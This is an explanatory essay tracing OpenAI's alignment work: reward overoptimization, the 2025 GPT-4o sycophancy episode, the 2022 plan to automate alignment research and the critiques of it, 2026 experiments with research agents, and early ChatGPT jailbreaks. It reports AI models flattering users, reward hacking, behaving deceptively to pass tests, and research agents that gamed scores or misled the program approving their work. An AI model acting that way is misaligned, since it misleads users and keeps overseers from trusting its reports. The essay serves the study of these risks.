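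When the labelers are real people, a reward model can go wrong in two ways. It may mispredict the labelers' choices, and the labelers may choose something other than what they want. The study measures only the first kind of error, which Gao and colleagues call its main limitation. They cite a robot hand from the 2017 experiments that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball because that was enough to satisfy the people watching. Even a reward model that predicted those people's choices perfectly would have taught the hand to do this.

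The gold model's judgments were also always consistent, whereas InstructGPT's labelers often disagreed with one another. The gold model shared its architecture with the proxies, so their errors may have been related. The peaks on these curves therefore don't show how far a developer can safely train on human feedback, though the rise and fall match what OpenAI had seen with real labelers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

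The second gap appeared in a widely used product three years later. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users found that it praised almost any idea. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is called sycophancy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

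OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. The company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, which cover such things as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Along with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes favor answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably made the model more sycophantic.

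The new model did well on standard evaluations before release, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. By Sunday, 27 April, the model's sycophancy was plain. OpenAI changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

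The trial was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the training. If flattery earns more approval, it will raise both the reward in training and the results of such a trial. The testers had only their impressions, but these depended less on what the training optimized.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's models should not be sycophantic under its published rules. He found it concerning that OpenAI had released "a model that so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

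This case differed from the 2022 experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no curve of reward against quality. The problem also came at least partly from a new, badly weighted signal, not just from training too long on an old one. But the case still shows why larger reward models and more data are not enough. Even with millions more ratings, a reward model that predicted every thumbs-up correctly would still have favored flattery.

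OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat behavioral problems, including deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good.

### Reward hacking in later systems

Gao and colleagues class overoptimization as a special case of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, a set of course notes, uses the same terms to describe the usual RLHF run, in which the training reward keeps climbing while results on other tests peak and then decline. Typical symptoms are long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and rare words repeated because the reward model scores them highly. The notes summarize practical experience and do not measure how common each symptom is.

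The stakes are higher for systems that act on their own for long periods. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2026 theoretical study by Henrik Marklund and colleagues, in which an agent uses an imperfect objective to choose among a very large number of possible outcomes. The study proves that the result is catastrophic with high probability, but the agent is simplified, so the proof is little help in estimating how often current systems would fail this way.

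OpenAI has also tried to get models to disclose reward hacking. *Researcher, Alignment Science*, an OpenAI job description, mentions work on "confessions", in which a model answers and then reports its own shortcomings, including invented facts, ignored instructions and reward hacking. A truthful report could expose a trick that the reward for the answer had missed. But developers would still need a way to reward honest confessions, and if they used another learned model to judge them, a policy could learn to exploit that model's errors too.

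## The August 2022 plan and the objections to it

By the summer of 2022, the alignment team had a training method that worked on tasks labelers could judge, and early evidence that models could help people judge harder ones. On 24 August, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeff Wu published *Our approach to alignment research*, which explained how OpenAI hoped to build on this work to reach aligned AGI. They wrote that no known solution to alignment would keep working however capable AI became, and that finding one was likely to be very difficult. They planned instead to build an AI system that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and to tackle the remaining problems with its help.

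The plan started with training on human feedback. InstructGPT had taken about 20,000 hours of it, and most requests on the API were easy enough for labelers to judge. OpenAI did not expect human feedback to be enough for AGI. Nobody can find every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper, and a model trained on the opinions of people who miss flaws might learn to tell them what they want to hear.

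The company therefore also wanted to train models to help people evaluate model outputs, mainly through recursive reward modeling. It counted the book summaries, WebGPT and the critique experiments as early examples, and it was preparing a set of programming tasks that people would find very hard to judge unaided. Once people could give reliable feedback on difficult work, OpenAI planned to use that feedback to train models to do alignment research.

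Suppose researchers want to know why a reward model favors long answers. In 2022, a researcher would think of an explanation, write the code to test it, run the experiment and write up the result. Under the plan, a model would propose 50 explanations, test the promising ones and write a report. The researcher would read the report alongside another model's critique and decide whether to believe it. If the finding held up, the company could use it to train the next model, which would do better research.

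OpenAI wanted to hand over "almost all of the cognitive labor" of alignment research to language models, while people spent more and more of their time reviewing. The company thought the models suited the job because they had already absorbed a great deal about human values from the internet and did not, by default, pursue goals of their own in the world. Much alignment research also consists of writing text or code, which a model can do without unrestricted access to the internet. The models of 2022 were not capable enough, and OpenAI did not know when later ones would be.

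### What has to be true for the plan to work

Leike had sketched the last part of the plan five months earlier, in an essay posted on 29 March 2022 on his personal blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. He described a minimal viable product for alignment, borrowing the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. Because people might not be able to find a complete solution to alignment unaided, he aimed for the smaller goal of a system aligned well enough to help align a more capable one.

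Leike thought alignment research had plenty of ideas but too few people to pursue them. Automation would let an organization produce more research by buying more computing power. Models can also work faster than people and try many things in parallel. He asked what the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future model would look like, and then the best of a million.

The August statement rests on three premises. OpenAI believed that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, especially with a model's help. If reviewing a result took as much insight as finding it, handing the research to AI would save little work, and mistakes would get through. OpenAI also believed that a fairly narrow system, with human-level ability only in the relevant fields, could do alignment research as well as people. Finally, it expected such a system to be easier to align than a general-purpose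 one or one much smarter than people. Otherwise the plan would be circular, because OpenAI would have to solve the problem of aligning more capable systems before it could build the system meant to help solve it.

Leike defended the premise about evaluation by arguing that if people cannot recognize a good alignment proposal even with AI assistance, they will also fail to adopt good proposals from other people. The difficulty would then affect every approach to alignment, not just his. This is a fair point, but the problem would be worse with a model. Human researchers produce proposals slowly and argue over them for years. A model could produce thousands, and training would favor whichever kind its reviewers tended to approve.

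On 5 December 2022, Leike published a longer defense, "Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach". Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism* preserves its opening, which gives five reasons for optimism. These include the modest goal and the ease of evaluation. He also thought that the team could make measurable progress step by step and that language models would become smart enough to do useful alignment work.

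His other reason was that AI had developed in a favorable direction. A few years earlier, AGI had seemed likely to come from agents that learned from scratch in games and simulated worlds by maximizing simple scores such as survival. Such agents would have known little about human values, so researchers would have had to teach them everything about what people want. Language models start with much of that knowledge, though they don't necessarily act on it.

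Leike was optimistic, but he wrote that developers must show that each new system they build is aligned well enough, and that aligning systems smarter than people would look very different from aligning the models of 2022. He was still optimistic the following year, when he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the team had "a real angle of attack on the problem" and would probably succeed.

### The limitations OpenAI listed

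OpenAI's statement ends with five limitations of the plan, including several that critics later raised. The company said the plan put too little emphasis on interpretability and robustness (keeping a model's behavior reliable on unfamiliar or hostile inputs), and that OpenAI was "currently underinvested" in both. Most of its interpretability research had stopped after Chris Olah and others left for Anthropic.

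OpenAI also warned in the plan that using AI to evaluate AI could amplify even subtle inconsistencies, biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant. For instance, if a critic model overlooks one kind of bug, people who rely on it will reward programs with that bug, and the next model will write more of them.

OpenAI acknowledged two other limitations. Aligning AGI probably involves very different problems from aligning InstructGPT, and if AI advanced in a sudden jump, most of the lessons from the 2022 work might not be directly useful. The hardest parts of alignment might also have nothing to do with building a good training signal, though OpenAI argued that such a signal would still be necessary.

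The last limitation could make the whole plan fail. Models that can meaningfully speed up alignment research might be no easier to align than AGI, and even the least capable useful model might be too dangerous if not properly aligned. In that case, OpenAI wrote, its own systems would not be much help with alignment.

The statement left out the question of whose values an AI system should follow. OpenAI called this important but did not discuss it.

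### MIRI's challenge

In December 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) responded to the plan through a colleague's post, *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*. They disagreed with the approach, which the post calls a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI". But they strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish the plan, because a written plan puts a company's crucial assumptions in one place where others can find the mistakes.

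In its post, MIRI challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too. Yudkowsky had the impression that neither company had one, though MIRI said it had not checked this with them. He and Soares were considering writing a critique of OpenAI's plan, and they asked readers to write their own critiques first and make MIRI's unnecessary.

Leike thanked the commenters and linked to his essay on optimism, which he did not expect to persuade most of them. When a reader asked about MIRI's own plan for solving alignment, a staff member answered that it did not currently have one. MIRI was helping to fund any idea with "a tiny scrap of hope" but knew of no research direction that offered a significant amount of hope. The objections do not depend on MIRI having an alternative, but a plan with a modest chance of success looks better when its sharpest critics have no alternative.

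One commenter spent about two hours listing the plan's hidden assumptions and found it unclear who at OpenAI had endorsed the plan. The commenter guessed that it belonged only to the alignment team, and that the team would try to make the best use of AI systems the rest of the company was going to build anyway. The commenter also called the plan a "meta-plan" because it describes building an AI to find a solution without describing the solution.

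The commenter also asked OpenAI to state its assumptions explicitly, publish predictions that could prove them wrong, and set up a procedure for changing course if the assumptions failed. *Our approach to alignment research* contains none of this. For example, it gives no test for deciding when a model has become capable enough to help or too dangerous to use.

### Too weak to help or too dangerous to use

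Commenters on Leike's essay traced the worry about dangerous research systems to Yudkowsky. As they described his view, an AI that could produce a workable plan for aligning AGI would have to be good at consequentialist reasoning, or choosing actions by predicting their consequences. A system that can plan how to solve a hard research problem might use the same skill to keep people from correcting it or shutting it down.

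In the discussion titled *[Link] Why I’m optimistic about OpenAI’s alignment approach*, one commenter thought that doing good alignment research requires such reasoning but that assisting with it does not. Google Docs, for example, helps alignment researchers without doing any planning. A tool that made researchers 20 percent more productive would be welcome, but it would not be a plan for solving alignment. Leike had promised more, since he wanted to overcome the shortage of researchers by buying computing power. The commenter expected systems capable of this to arrive too late in AI development for anyone to rely on them.

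Leike replied that the useful question is how much consequentialist reasoning it would take to do 95 or 99 percent of the work. His example was a theorem-proving program trained like AlphaZero, DeepMind's system that learned board games by playing against itself. Such a program plans how to prove a theorem but has no goals for anything that happens after the proof. He thought much would depend on where developers set the boundaries of an episode, the stretch of activity over which a system earns its reward, and acknowledged that this raised tricky open questions.

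The example works because a proof has a clear end and a program can check it. A research project may take months, and its value may depend on what other people do with the results. Developers who want better research will therefore be tempted to reward systems over longer periods. The commenter had worried about this incentive, and pointed out that dangerous planning ability would at first look like an AI getting better at its job, so OpenAI might not notice it.

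Another critic in the MIRI discussion thought language models would be too weak to help with alignment research. The critic said they were bad at mathematics and long chains of reasoning, and expected them to produce "alignment-themed babble" that might inspire a researcher about as often as a walk or a shower. In the critic's view, any system that could produce valuable new ideas about alignment would already be close to human-level intelligence. The criticisms of mathematics and reasoning were reasonable in 2022 but do not describe the models of 2026. There is also now some evidence from Anthropic against the broader suggestion that nothing useful lies between a toy and a human-level mind.

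### Experts who disagree about good research

Alignment research rarely comes with a test as simple as the one for factoring a large number, where anyone can multiply the proposed factors and check the result. Informed readers had not even agreed on whether InstructGPT and WebGPT counted as alignment research.

If specialists cannot agree on which alignment research is good, a company that trains a model on its own researchers' judgments will get a model that produces work those researchers consider good. The model might be very productive within their school of thought but share all of its blind spots.

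OpenAI recognized that a correct answer can look wrong, and gave the example of move 37 in a match played by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. The move was so unusual that experts at first took it for a mistake. The company wanted assistants that would help people distinguish creative solutions from deceptive ones. The rest of a Go game shows whether a move was good, but an alignment proposal might have no such test until someone builds the system it was meant to make safe.

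One commenter pressed Leike on the philosophical questions in alignment, such as which computations are conscious or how an AI should help a user whose goals are confused. The commenter argued that people are prone to accept bad philosophical ideas in the short run, and that nobody fully understands how they correct them in the long run. AI-written arguments could make people more likely to accept bad ideas and could also disrupt the process of correcting them.

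Leike conceded that he was less optimistic about philosophy than about technical research, because philosophy is often much harder to evaluate, and evaluating it might not always be easier than producing it. He could imagine a "highly charismatic AI-written manifesto" that was persuasive and very hard to refute, though that danger is smaller with claims about mathematics, algorithms or data. But he doubted that many new philosophical problems needed solving to prevent the worst outcomes, and he thought questions about the moral status of AI could wait.

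The commenter answered that a short list can still be a big problem. If AI were good at everything except philosophy, people would discover this only once they had very powerful systems. If it only seemed good at philosophy, they might not discover the problem at all. The commenter suggested training models on every kind of reasoning at once, instead of leaving the hardest until last, so that a weakness would show up early.

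Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's early work on language models and human feedback, developed the worry about evaluation further in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), written with Aleksandr Bowkis and two others. They were concerned that research could look convincing but contain critical errors that both people and AI systems overlook, so that a company would deploy the next system in the mistaken belief that it was aligned. They argued that this is likely because alignment research includes important tasks that have no precise standard of success and are hard to supervise. They set aside sabotage of the research by an AI, and also the possibility that nobody finds a solution, since in that case people would at least know they had failed.

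A made-up example shows why shared errors matter. Suppose a model produces 1,000 proposals, of which ten are sound. A reviewer accepts 90 percent of the sound ones and, by mistake, 5 percent of the others. That gives nine sound proposals and about 50 unsound ones, so only 15 percent of the accepted proposals are sound. If a second reviewer has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently, 77 percent of the proposals that both accept will be sound. If the second reviewer accepts the same 50 unsound proposals, the extra review removes none of them. Two reviewers from the same laboratory, or two copies of one model, may well make the same mistakes.

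In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith discusses Leike's minimal viable product and also begins with evaluation problems in AI systems that are not working against people. Carlsmith argues that even if neither people nor automated researchers could solve alignment in time, automated research would still be extremely useful for producing evidence of danger. Such evidence may be easier to check than a proposed solution, because one reproducible example of a model misbehaving is enough to show a problem exists.

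### Goals that good behavior does not reveal

OpenAI planned to judge models by their outputs, which do not reveal why a model produced them. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a model to adopt the goal its developers are training it for, rather than another goal that leads to the same behavior in training. Leike had explained the idea in a May 2022 post, but the term does not appear in the August statement.

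A commenter in the MIRI discussion put the objection in terms of probability. An intelligent model that has the wrong goals and knows it is in training has a good reason to behave well, because developers will modify or discard it otherwise. Observers learn about a model's goals by comparing how likely its behavior would be under each possibility:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{misaligned}\mid\text{good})} = \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})}\times\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{aligned})}{P(\text{good}\mid\text{misaligned})}$$

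Here "good" means that the model behaved well. Suppose observers initially think there is a 10 percent chance that the model is aligned. If aligned and misaligned models both pass a test 99 percent of the time, the last fraction is 1, and a pass leaves the chance at 10 percent. The commenter believed that the same was true of every sufficiently intelligent model, and therefore that no amount of selection on behavior could favor the right goals.

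The result changes if misaligned models sometimes fail the tests. If they pass only half the time, one pass raises the probability of alignment from 10 to 18 percent, and ten passes raise it to 99 percent. This assumes that the ten tests are independent. A misaligned model that has learned to recognize tests will pass all of them, giving observers unjustified confidence that it is aligned.

The disagreement is therefore about which abilities appear first. Another commenter, who had spoken to researchers working on language models, thought OpenAI expected models to become good research assistants long before they could work out that deception would benefit them. For a few years, they might have a graduate student's research skills but almost no ability to deceive.

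Leike agreed that motives matter, and distinguished two possible sources. A model might take its goals from the reward model, which developers can test extensively and perhaps learn to interpret, or it might develop them internally, through a process that nobody can inspect. He was optimistic about testing behavior, and about testing reward models on both ordinary inputs and inputs chosen to break them. Such testing is a good safeguard for goals that come from the reward model, but it protects much less against goals the model develops internally.

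The objection about evaluation becomes more serious if a model is deceptive, because it will choose the errors its reviewers are least likely to notice, whereas a careful reader has some chance of noticing an honest assistant's errors. Interpretability research is the most obvious defense, and OpenAI had admitted to doing too little of it. The commenter who had listed the plan's assumptions objected that if OpenAI thought interpretability necessary, some step of the plan should have relied on it, and none did. The commenter compared this to a theorem that assumes something its proof never uses, which is usually a sign of a mistake in the proof.

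### Speeding up AI research as well

Leike had raised the fourth major objection himself in March 2022. Empirical alignment researchers spend most of their time on the same activities as other machine learning researchers, such as writing code, running experiments and reading results. A system that could do this work for alignment could also do it for the rest of AI, and a similar system might speed up AI progress more than it sped up alignment. He replied that by the time a model could make significant contributions to alignment, other people would already be automating machine learning research. If the capability of models was the main obstacle to that automation, his team's work would not change the overall pace.

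Some readers used this reply as an argument against the plan. If other researchers were going to automate machine learning anyway, the alignment team could leave that to them and work on things that only help safety, such as interpretability. Otherwise, the team would be speeding up AI progress by automating it.

The critic with the long list saw three ways the plan might still work. The assistants might be useful only for alignment, OpenAI might keep them away from everyone else, or there might be enough time to solve alignment even if AI research sped up too. The critic believed none of these. Another reader pointed out a fourth possibility, that the balance between alignment and other AI research could change. A safety-conscious laboratory with a lead might put a far larger share of its computing power into alignment just before AGI than it did at the time. The critic agreed and concluded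 that the outcome would depend on how much the assistants sped up each kind of research and how well OpenAI could restrict their use.

OpenAI's record did not make restriction look likely. It sold access to its best models, and the August statement promised to share any useful research model with outside alignment researchers. *My thoughts on OpenAI’s alignment plan*, one of the answers to MIRI's challenge, argues that the plan would require an unusually strong safety culture and security. Leike and his team could not provide these on their own, since the executives decided what the company released and how it used its computing power.

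A sympathetic reader suggested that the team might have had little choice. If it had to either use language models for alignment or be left behind once others automated AI research, the reader would have written a similar plan, but without Leike's optimism.

### Agents that fix known failures

By 2026, researchers could test parts of the plan on real systems. The most encouraging results came from Anthropic in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents train misbehavior out of other models. The researchers chose ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks (inputs designed to get a model to do what its training should make it refuse).

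For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it, and then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. A separate program scored the result and posted it where the other agents could see it. The agents could not use a stronger model to generate training data, so they could not copy its good behavior.

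The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closes on each benchmark, or standard test:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{\text{optimum}-\text{baseline}}$$

If a model starts at 0.6 on a test with a maximum of 1 and training raises it to 0.8, the method has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. A method that closes 50, 50 and 2 percent of three gaps has an ordinary average of 34 percent but a geometric mean of 17 percent, and a method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's performance on tests of mathematics, knowledge and following instructions.

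The agents improved their scores on all ten failures. Their top-ranked methods also beat the untrained model on a held-out benchmark, and the methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The gains were often partial. In two sycophancy runs with the complete system, the agents closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. The researchers carried out these proposals, which covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method did better on all seven. On average, the agents overtook the people after 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

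This is weaker evidence against people than it sounds, because they could not see any results or revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck. The scoring rule also puts first drafts at a disadvantage, since a good idea that leaves one benchmark unchanged gets no credit. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. A fairer test of whether agents need human guidance may be the one in which 30 runs started from a person's idea and another 30 chose their own. Both groups did about equally well.

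Another of their experiments closely resembles OpenAI's 2022 description of one model helping to align a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on a general index of AI ability. The early version had received some initial alignment training but not most of it. Training on about 2,400 examples from Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score in an automated audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5's data was meant to fix, so the scores don't measure overall alignment.

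These results make it hard to argue that AI systems must be either useless for alignment research or too dangerous to run. They are much weaker evidence about whether people can evaluate such research, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems that already had good tests. Other researchers had spent years building the benchmarks, and the agents searched for ways to raise the scores. The agents would have had no score to raise for a failure that nobody had yet discovered. When they had only one benchmark to improve, their methods did not generalize, so the results depended heavily on the quality of earlier human work.

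Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model, hoping that random variation would raise its score. Ten built training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight tried to mislead the program that approved their proposals. None of the methods reported in the paper came from cheating. But the agents were not trying hard to hide what they did, and another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision about which attempts counted as cheating, so the true rate could be higher.

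Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to slow this kind of research. An agent can try hundreds of ideas when each takes half an hour. If a failure appears only after a model has worked on its own for days, every test will be slow and expensive. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get. Leike, who now works at Anthropic, is also cautious about what today's models can show. He told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn’t solved*, "We’re still doing alignment ‘on easy mode’ since our models aren’t really superhuman yet".

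### Research questions without a benchmark

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) tested agents on questions without a ready-made score, using a method it calls shadow evaluations. Researchers give an agent the central question of a good but still unpublished paper, so the agent cannot find the answer online. That unpublished paper's own authors then grade what the agent produces.

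The researchers did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed all the engineering without human help but could not make substantial progress on the research questions.

In 2022 OpenAI hoped that models would eventually "conceive, implement, study, and develop" alignment techniques. The study found that its agents could handle implementation but were weak at other critical parts of research. Two cases cannot establish how often agents fail, and the questions came from AI research in general rather than alignment specifically. The researchers may also have preferred approaches that resembled their own. Anthropic's agents, by contrast, succeeded when they received automated feedback on their progress after every attempt, but the agents in this study had no such feedback.

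The study also bears on how easy research is to evaluate. The researchers used the original authors as judges because they considered ordinary blind peer review overstretched, inconsistent and often poor. The authors had already worked on the same question for their own paper, so they were unusually well prepared to spot a weak answer. OpenAI's reviewers would usually lack that advantage, because the purpose of automating research is to answer questions that nobody has worked through.

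### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal, set the previous autumn, of creating an automated research intern. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes the definition of such an intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

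The announcement supports Leike's expectation that language models would become capable enough to do real research. But OpenAI set the goal, defined it and measured its own success, and people still choose the research priorities. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI's figure for agents' workdays measures how much work the company gives them, not how many researchers they could replace.

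OpenAI also uses the intern to speed up AI research in general, not alignment research in particular, as the critics of 2022 had predicted. The announcement does not show that alignment is gaining ground on capabilities, and it came a day after the company acknowledged another incident of misalignment. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his own post at the same time. Pachocki warned that the acceleration was creating new dangers, and called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to make safety rules mandatory.

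## ChatGPT and the jailbreaks of December 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three months after publishing its alignment plan. It had trained the chatbot with the alignment team's method and offered it free as a "research preview". In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT and asked users for feedback on its strengths and weaknesses. InstructGPT had mainly reached API customers, whereas anyone could sign up for ChatGPT. Within days, people reported jailbreaks that got it to give answers OpenAI had trained it to refuse.

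### From single answers to conversations

To make ChatGPT, OpenAI started with a GPT-3.5 series model that had finished its original training in early 2022, and followed the same three steps as for InstructGPT. The main change was in the data.

For supervised fine-tuning, labelers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They could consult a model's suggestions while writing the assistant's replies. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue form.

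For the comparisons, labelers chatted with the model. OpenAI then picked one of the model's messages at random, had the model write several alternatives to it, and asked labelers to rank them. Suppose a labeler asks for a bread recipe, mentions in the next message that they have no oven, and then asks how long the bread will take. A reply that gives the baking time would answer the last question alone, but it should rank low because the labeler has no oven. Most of InstructGPT's prompts were single requests, so its reward model was trained on few comparisons like this.

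OpenAI repeated the ranking and reinforcement learning steps several times, which let ChatGPT's reward models learn from the kind of answer the policy was currently producing. Gao and colleagues expected this to delay overoptimization.

OpenAI had put helpfulness first when training InstructGPT, but it tried to train ChatGPT to refuse inappropriate requests. It also used a separate filter, the Moderation API, to warn about or block some kinds of unsafe content.

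The launch post compares InstructGPT's and ChatGPT's answers to a question about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT accepts the premise and describes how excited he was. ChatGPT first points out that he died in 1506, then describes what a visit might have been like. InstructGPT had also accepted the false premise about eating socks after meditation, so this was progress on a known weakness. However, this is a single example chosen by OpenAI, which published no figures comparing the two models. It also did not disclose ChatGPT's size or the number of conversations it was trained on.

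### Who built it

Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he thought John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. The credits in the launch post fit this. They list 87 people, starting with Schulman, Barret Zoph, Christina Kim and Jacob Hilton. Jan Leike, Ryan Lowe, Long Ouyang and Diogo Almeida, who had all worked on InstructGPT, appear further down, and Jeff Wu is not listed. The order of the names is weak evidence about who did the work, but it suggests that the alignment team supplied the method and some of the people, while another group ran the project.

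That group had seen what it called obvious limitations before the launch, according to techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024). Its members debated releasing a narrower tool instead, to help with meetings, writing or code. Schulman argued for keeping the product broad. Others wanted to wait for GPT-4, which was already in development. The team considered chatbots a backwater with no successful precedents, and Meta had just withdrawn its model Galactica after it generated false research.

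A narrow tool is also easier to test than a broad one. Developers can test a meeting summarizer by collecting a few thousand transcripts and checking the summaries. People can ask a general chatbot about anything, in any words, so a sample of test questions will miss most of what they type.

OpenAI wrote that lessons from releasing GPT-3 and Codex had shaped ChatGPT's safeguards, and that RLHF had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful outputs. It did not describe its pre-launch tests or give their results. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison quotes a press account saying that many employees who were not directly involved in the launch, including some in safety roles, did not realize it had happened. Others may have reviewed the model beforehand, but OpenAI evidently did not treat the release as something its whole safety staff needed to prepare for.

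### The faults OpenAI admitted

In the launch post, OpenAI warned that ChatGPT would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias, despite its efforts to make the model refuse. It expected the filter to miss some unsafe content and to block some that was harmless. The model also tended to guess what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking, and it wrote too much. OpenAI attributed the long answers to labelers' preference for replies that looked more comprehensive and to overoptimization. For the latter, it cited the 2020 summary study and the paper by Gao and colleagues.

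Another fault, sensitivity to small changes in wording, turned out to matter for the jailbreaks. ChatGPT might claim not to know something, then answer correctly when the user rephrased the question slightly.

The first problem on OpenAI's list was answers that sound plausible but are wrong or make no sense. OpenAI gave three reasons why this was hard to fix, and each follows from how the model was trained.

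The first is that reinforcement learning had no source of truth, only the reward model's prediction of what labelers would like. A simple scoring scheme shows the effect. Suppose a labeler gives 1 point for an answer that seems right, takes away 1 point for an error they notice, and gives nothing for "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of being right loses 0.8 points on average by guessing, provided the labeler catches every error. If the labeler catches only 40 percent of errors and rewards the rest as correct, the same guess earns

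$$0.1 + 0.9 \times (0.6 - 0.4) = 0.28$$

points on average. Guessing now pays better than admitting ignorance, even when the model is almost certainly wrong.

Labelers could punish errors more severely, but then OpenAI's second reason applies, that a more cautious model declines questions it could have answered correctly. If the labeler catches every error and deducts 4 points for each, a model with a 70 percent chance of being right loses half a point on average by answering, so it learns to decline.

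The third reason is that labelers write the example conversations from their own knowledge, while the ideal reply depends on what the model has learned. If a labeler correctly names the birthplace of a minor poet who was absent from the model's earlier training data, the example trains the model to name a birthplace even for poets it has no information about. A labeler who admits not knowing trains the model to withhold an answer it may be able to give.

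One of the sample conversations in the launch post contains an error of this kind. A user asks for help with a program in the language Go that fails to report an error. ChatGPT suggests that the program never closes a certain channel, a connection that carries data between parts of a program. But the second line of the user's code already sets the channel to close, and closing it a second time would crash the program. ChatGPT's suggested correction also misspells the channel's name. ChatGPT hedges by calling the unclosed channel "one potential issue", but it states as fact that the code never closes it.

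### A million users in five days

According to the account Willison quotes, some employees ran a betting pool on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, announced on Twitter that ChatGPT had passed a million users within five days.

Many of ChatGPT's first users tried to find its limits. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings* (2022), a newsletter article from the week after the launch, describes an "avalanche of tweets" from people in AI who were testing the chatbot, with sometimes impressive and sometimes troubling results. A VentureBeat reporter wrote in *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* that she had plainly asked for antisemitic jokes and was glad to find safeguards in place. Other users soon found that when ChatGPT refused a request, it might comply if they reworded it.

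When ChatGPT launched, users could report bad outputs and filter mistakes through the chat page, and a feedback contest offered up to $500 in API credits. OpenAI's launch post suggests the company was more interested in harm that could occur in ordinary use, without anyone trying to cause it, than in jailbreaks. It also particularly wanted reports that revealed new risks.

By March 2023 OpenAI had updated ChatGPT several times. A report from that month, quoted by Willison (2023), describes how the company's researchers used adversarial training against jailbreaks. One chatbot writes text meant to make another break its rules. When an attack succeeds, the researchers add it to ChatGPT's training data in the hope that the model will learn to ignore attacks like it. This is much cheaper than paying people to search for failures. But it finds only the kinds of attack that the attacking chatbot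 can generate, and the public had already proved more inventive than the people who tested ChatGPT before the launch.

### What a thousand tests can miss

Suppose a model fails in one conversation out of 10,000, and its developers check 1,000 conversations of the same kind. The chance that they see at least one failure is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.095,$$

or a little under 10 percent. In a million conversations, the same fault appears about 100 times.

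Testing can also miss rare failures. A model that fails in an average of three out of 1,000 conversations has a 5 percent chance of passing all 1,000 tests. Developers who see no failures in 1,000 tests can therefore be reasonably confident only that the model will fail in fewer than about 3,000 out of a million conversations.

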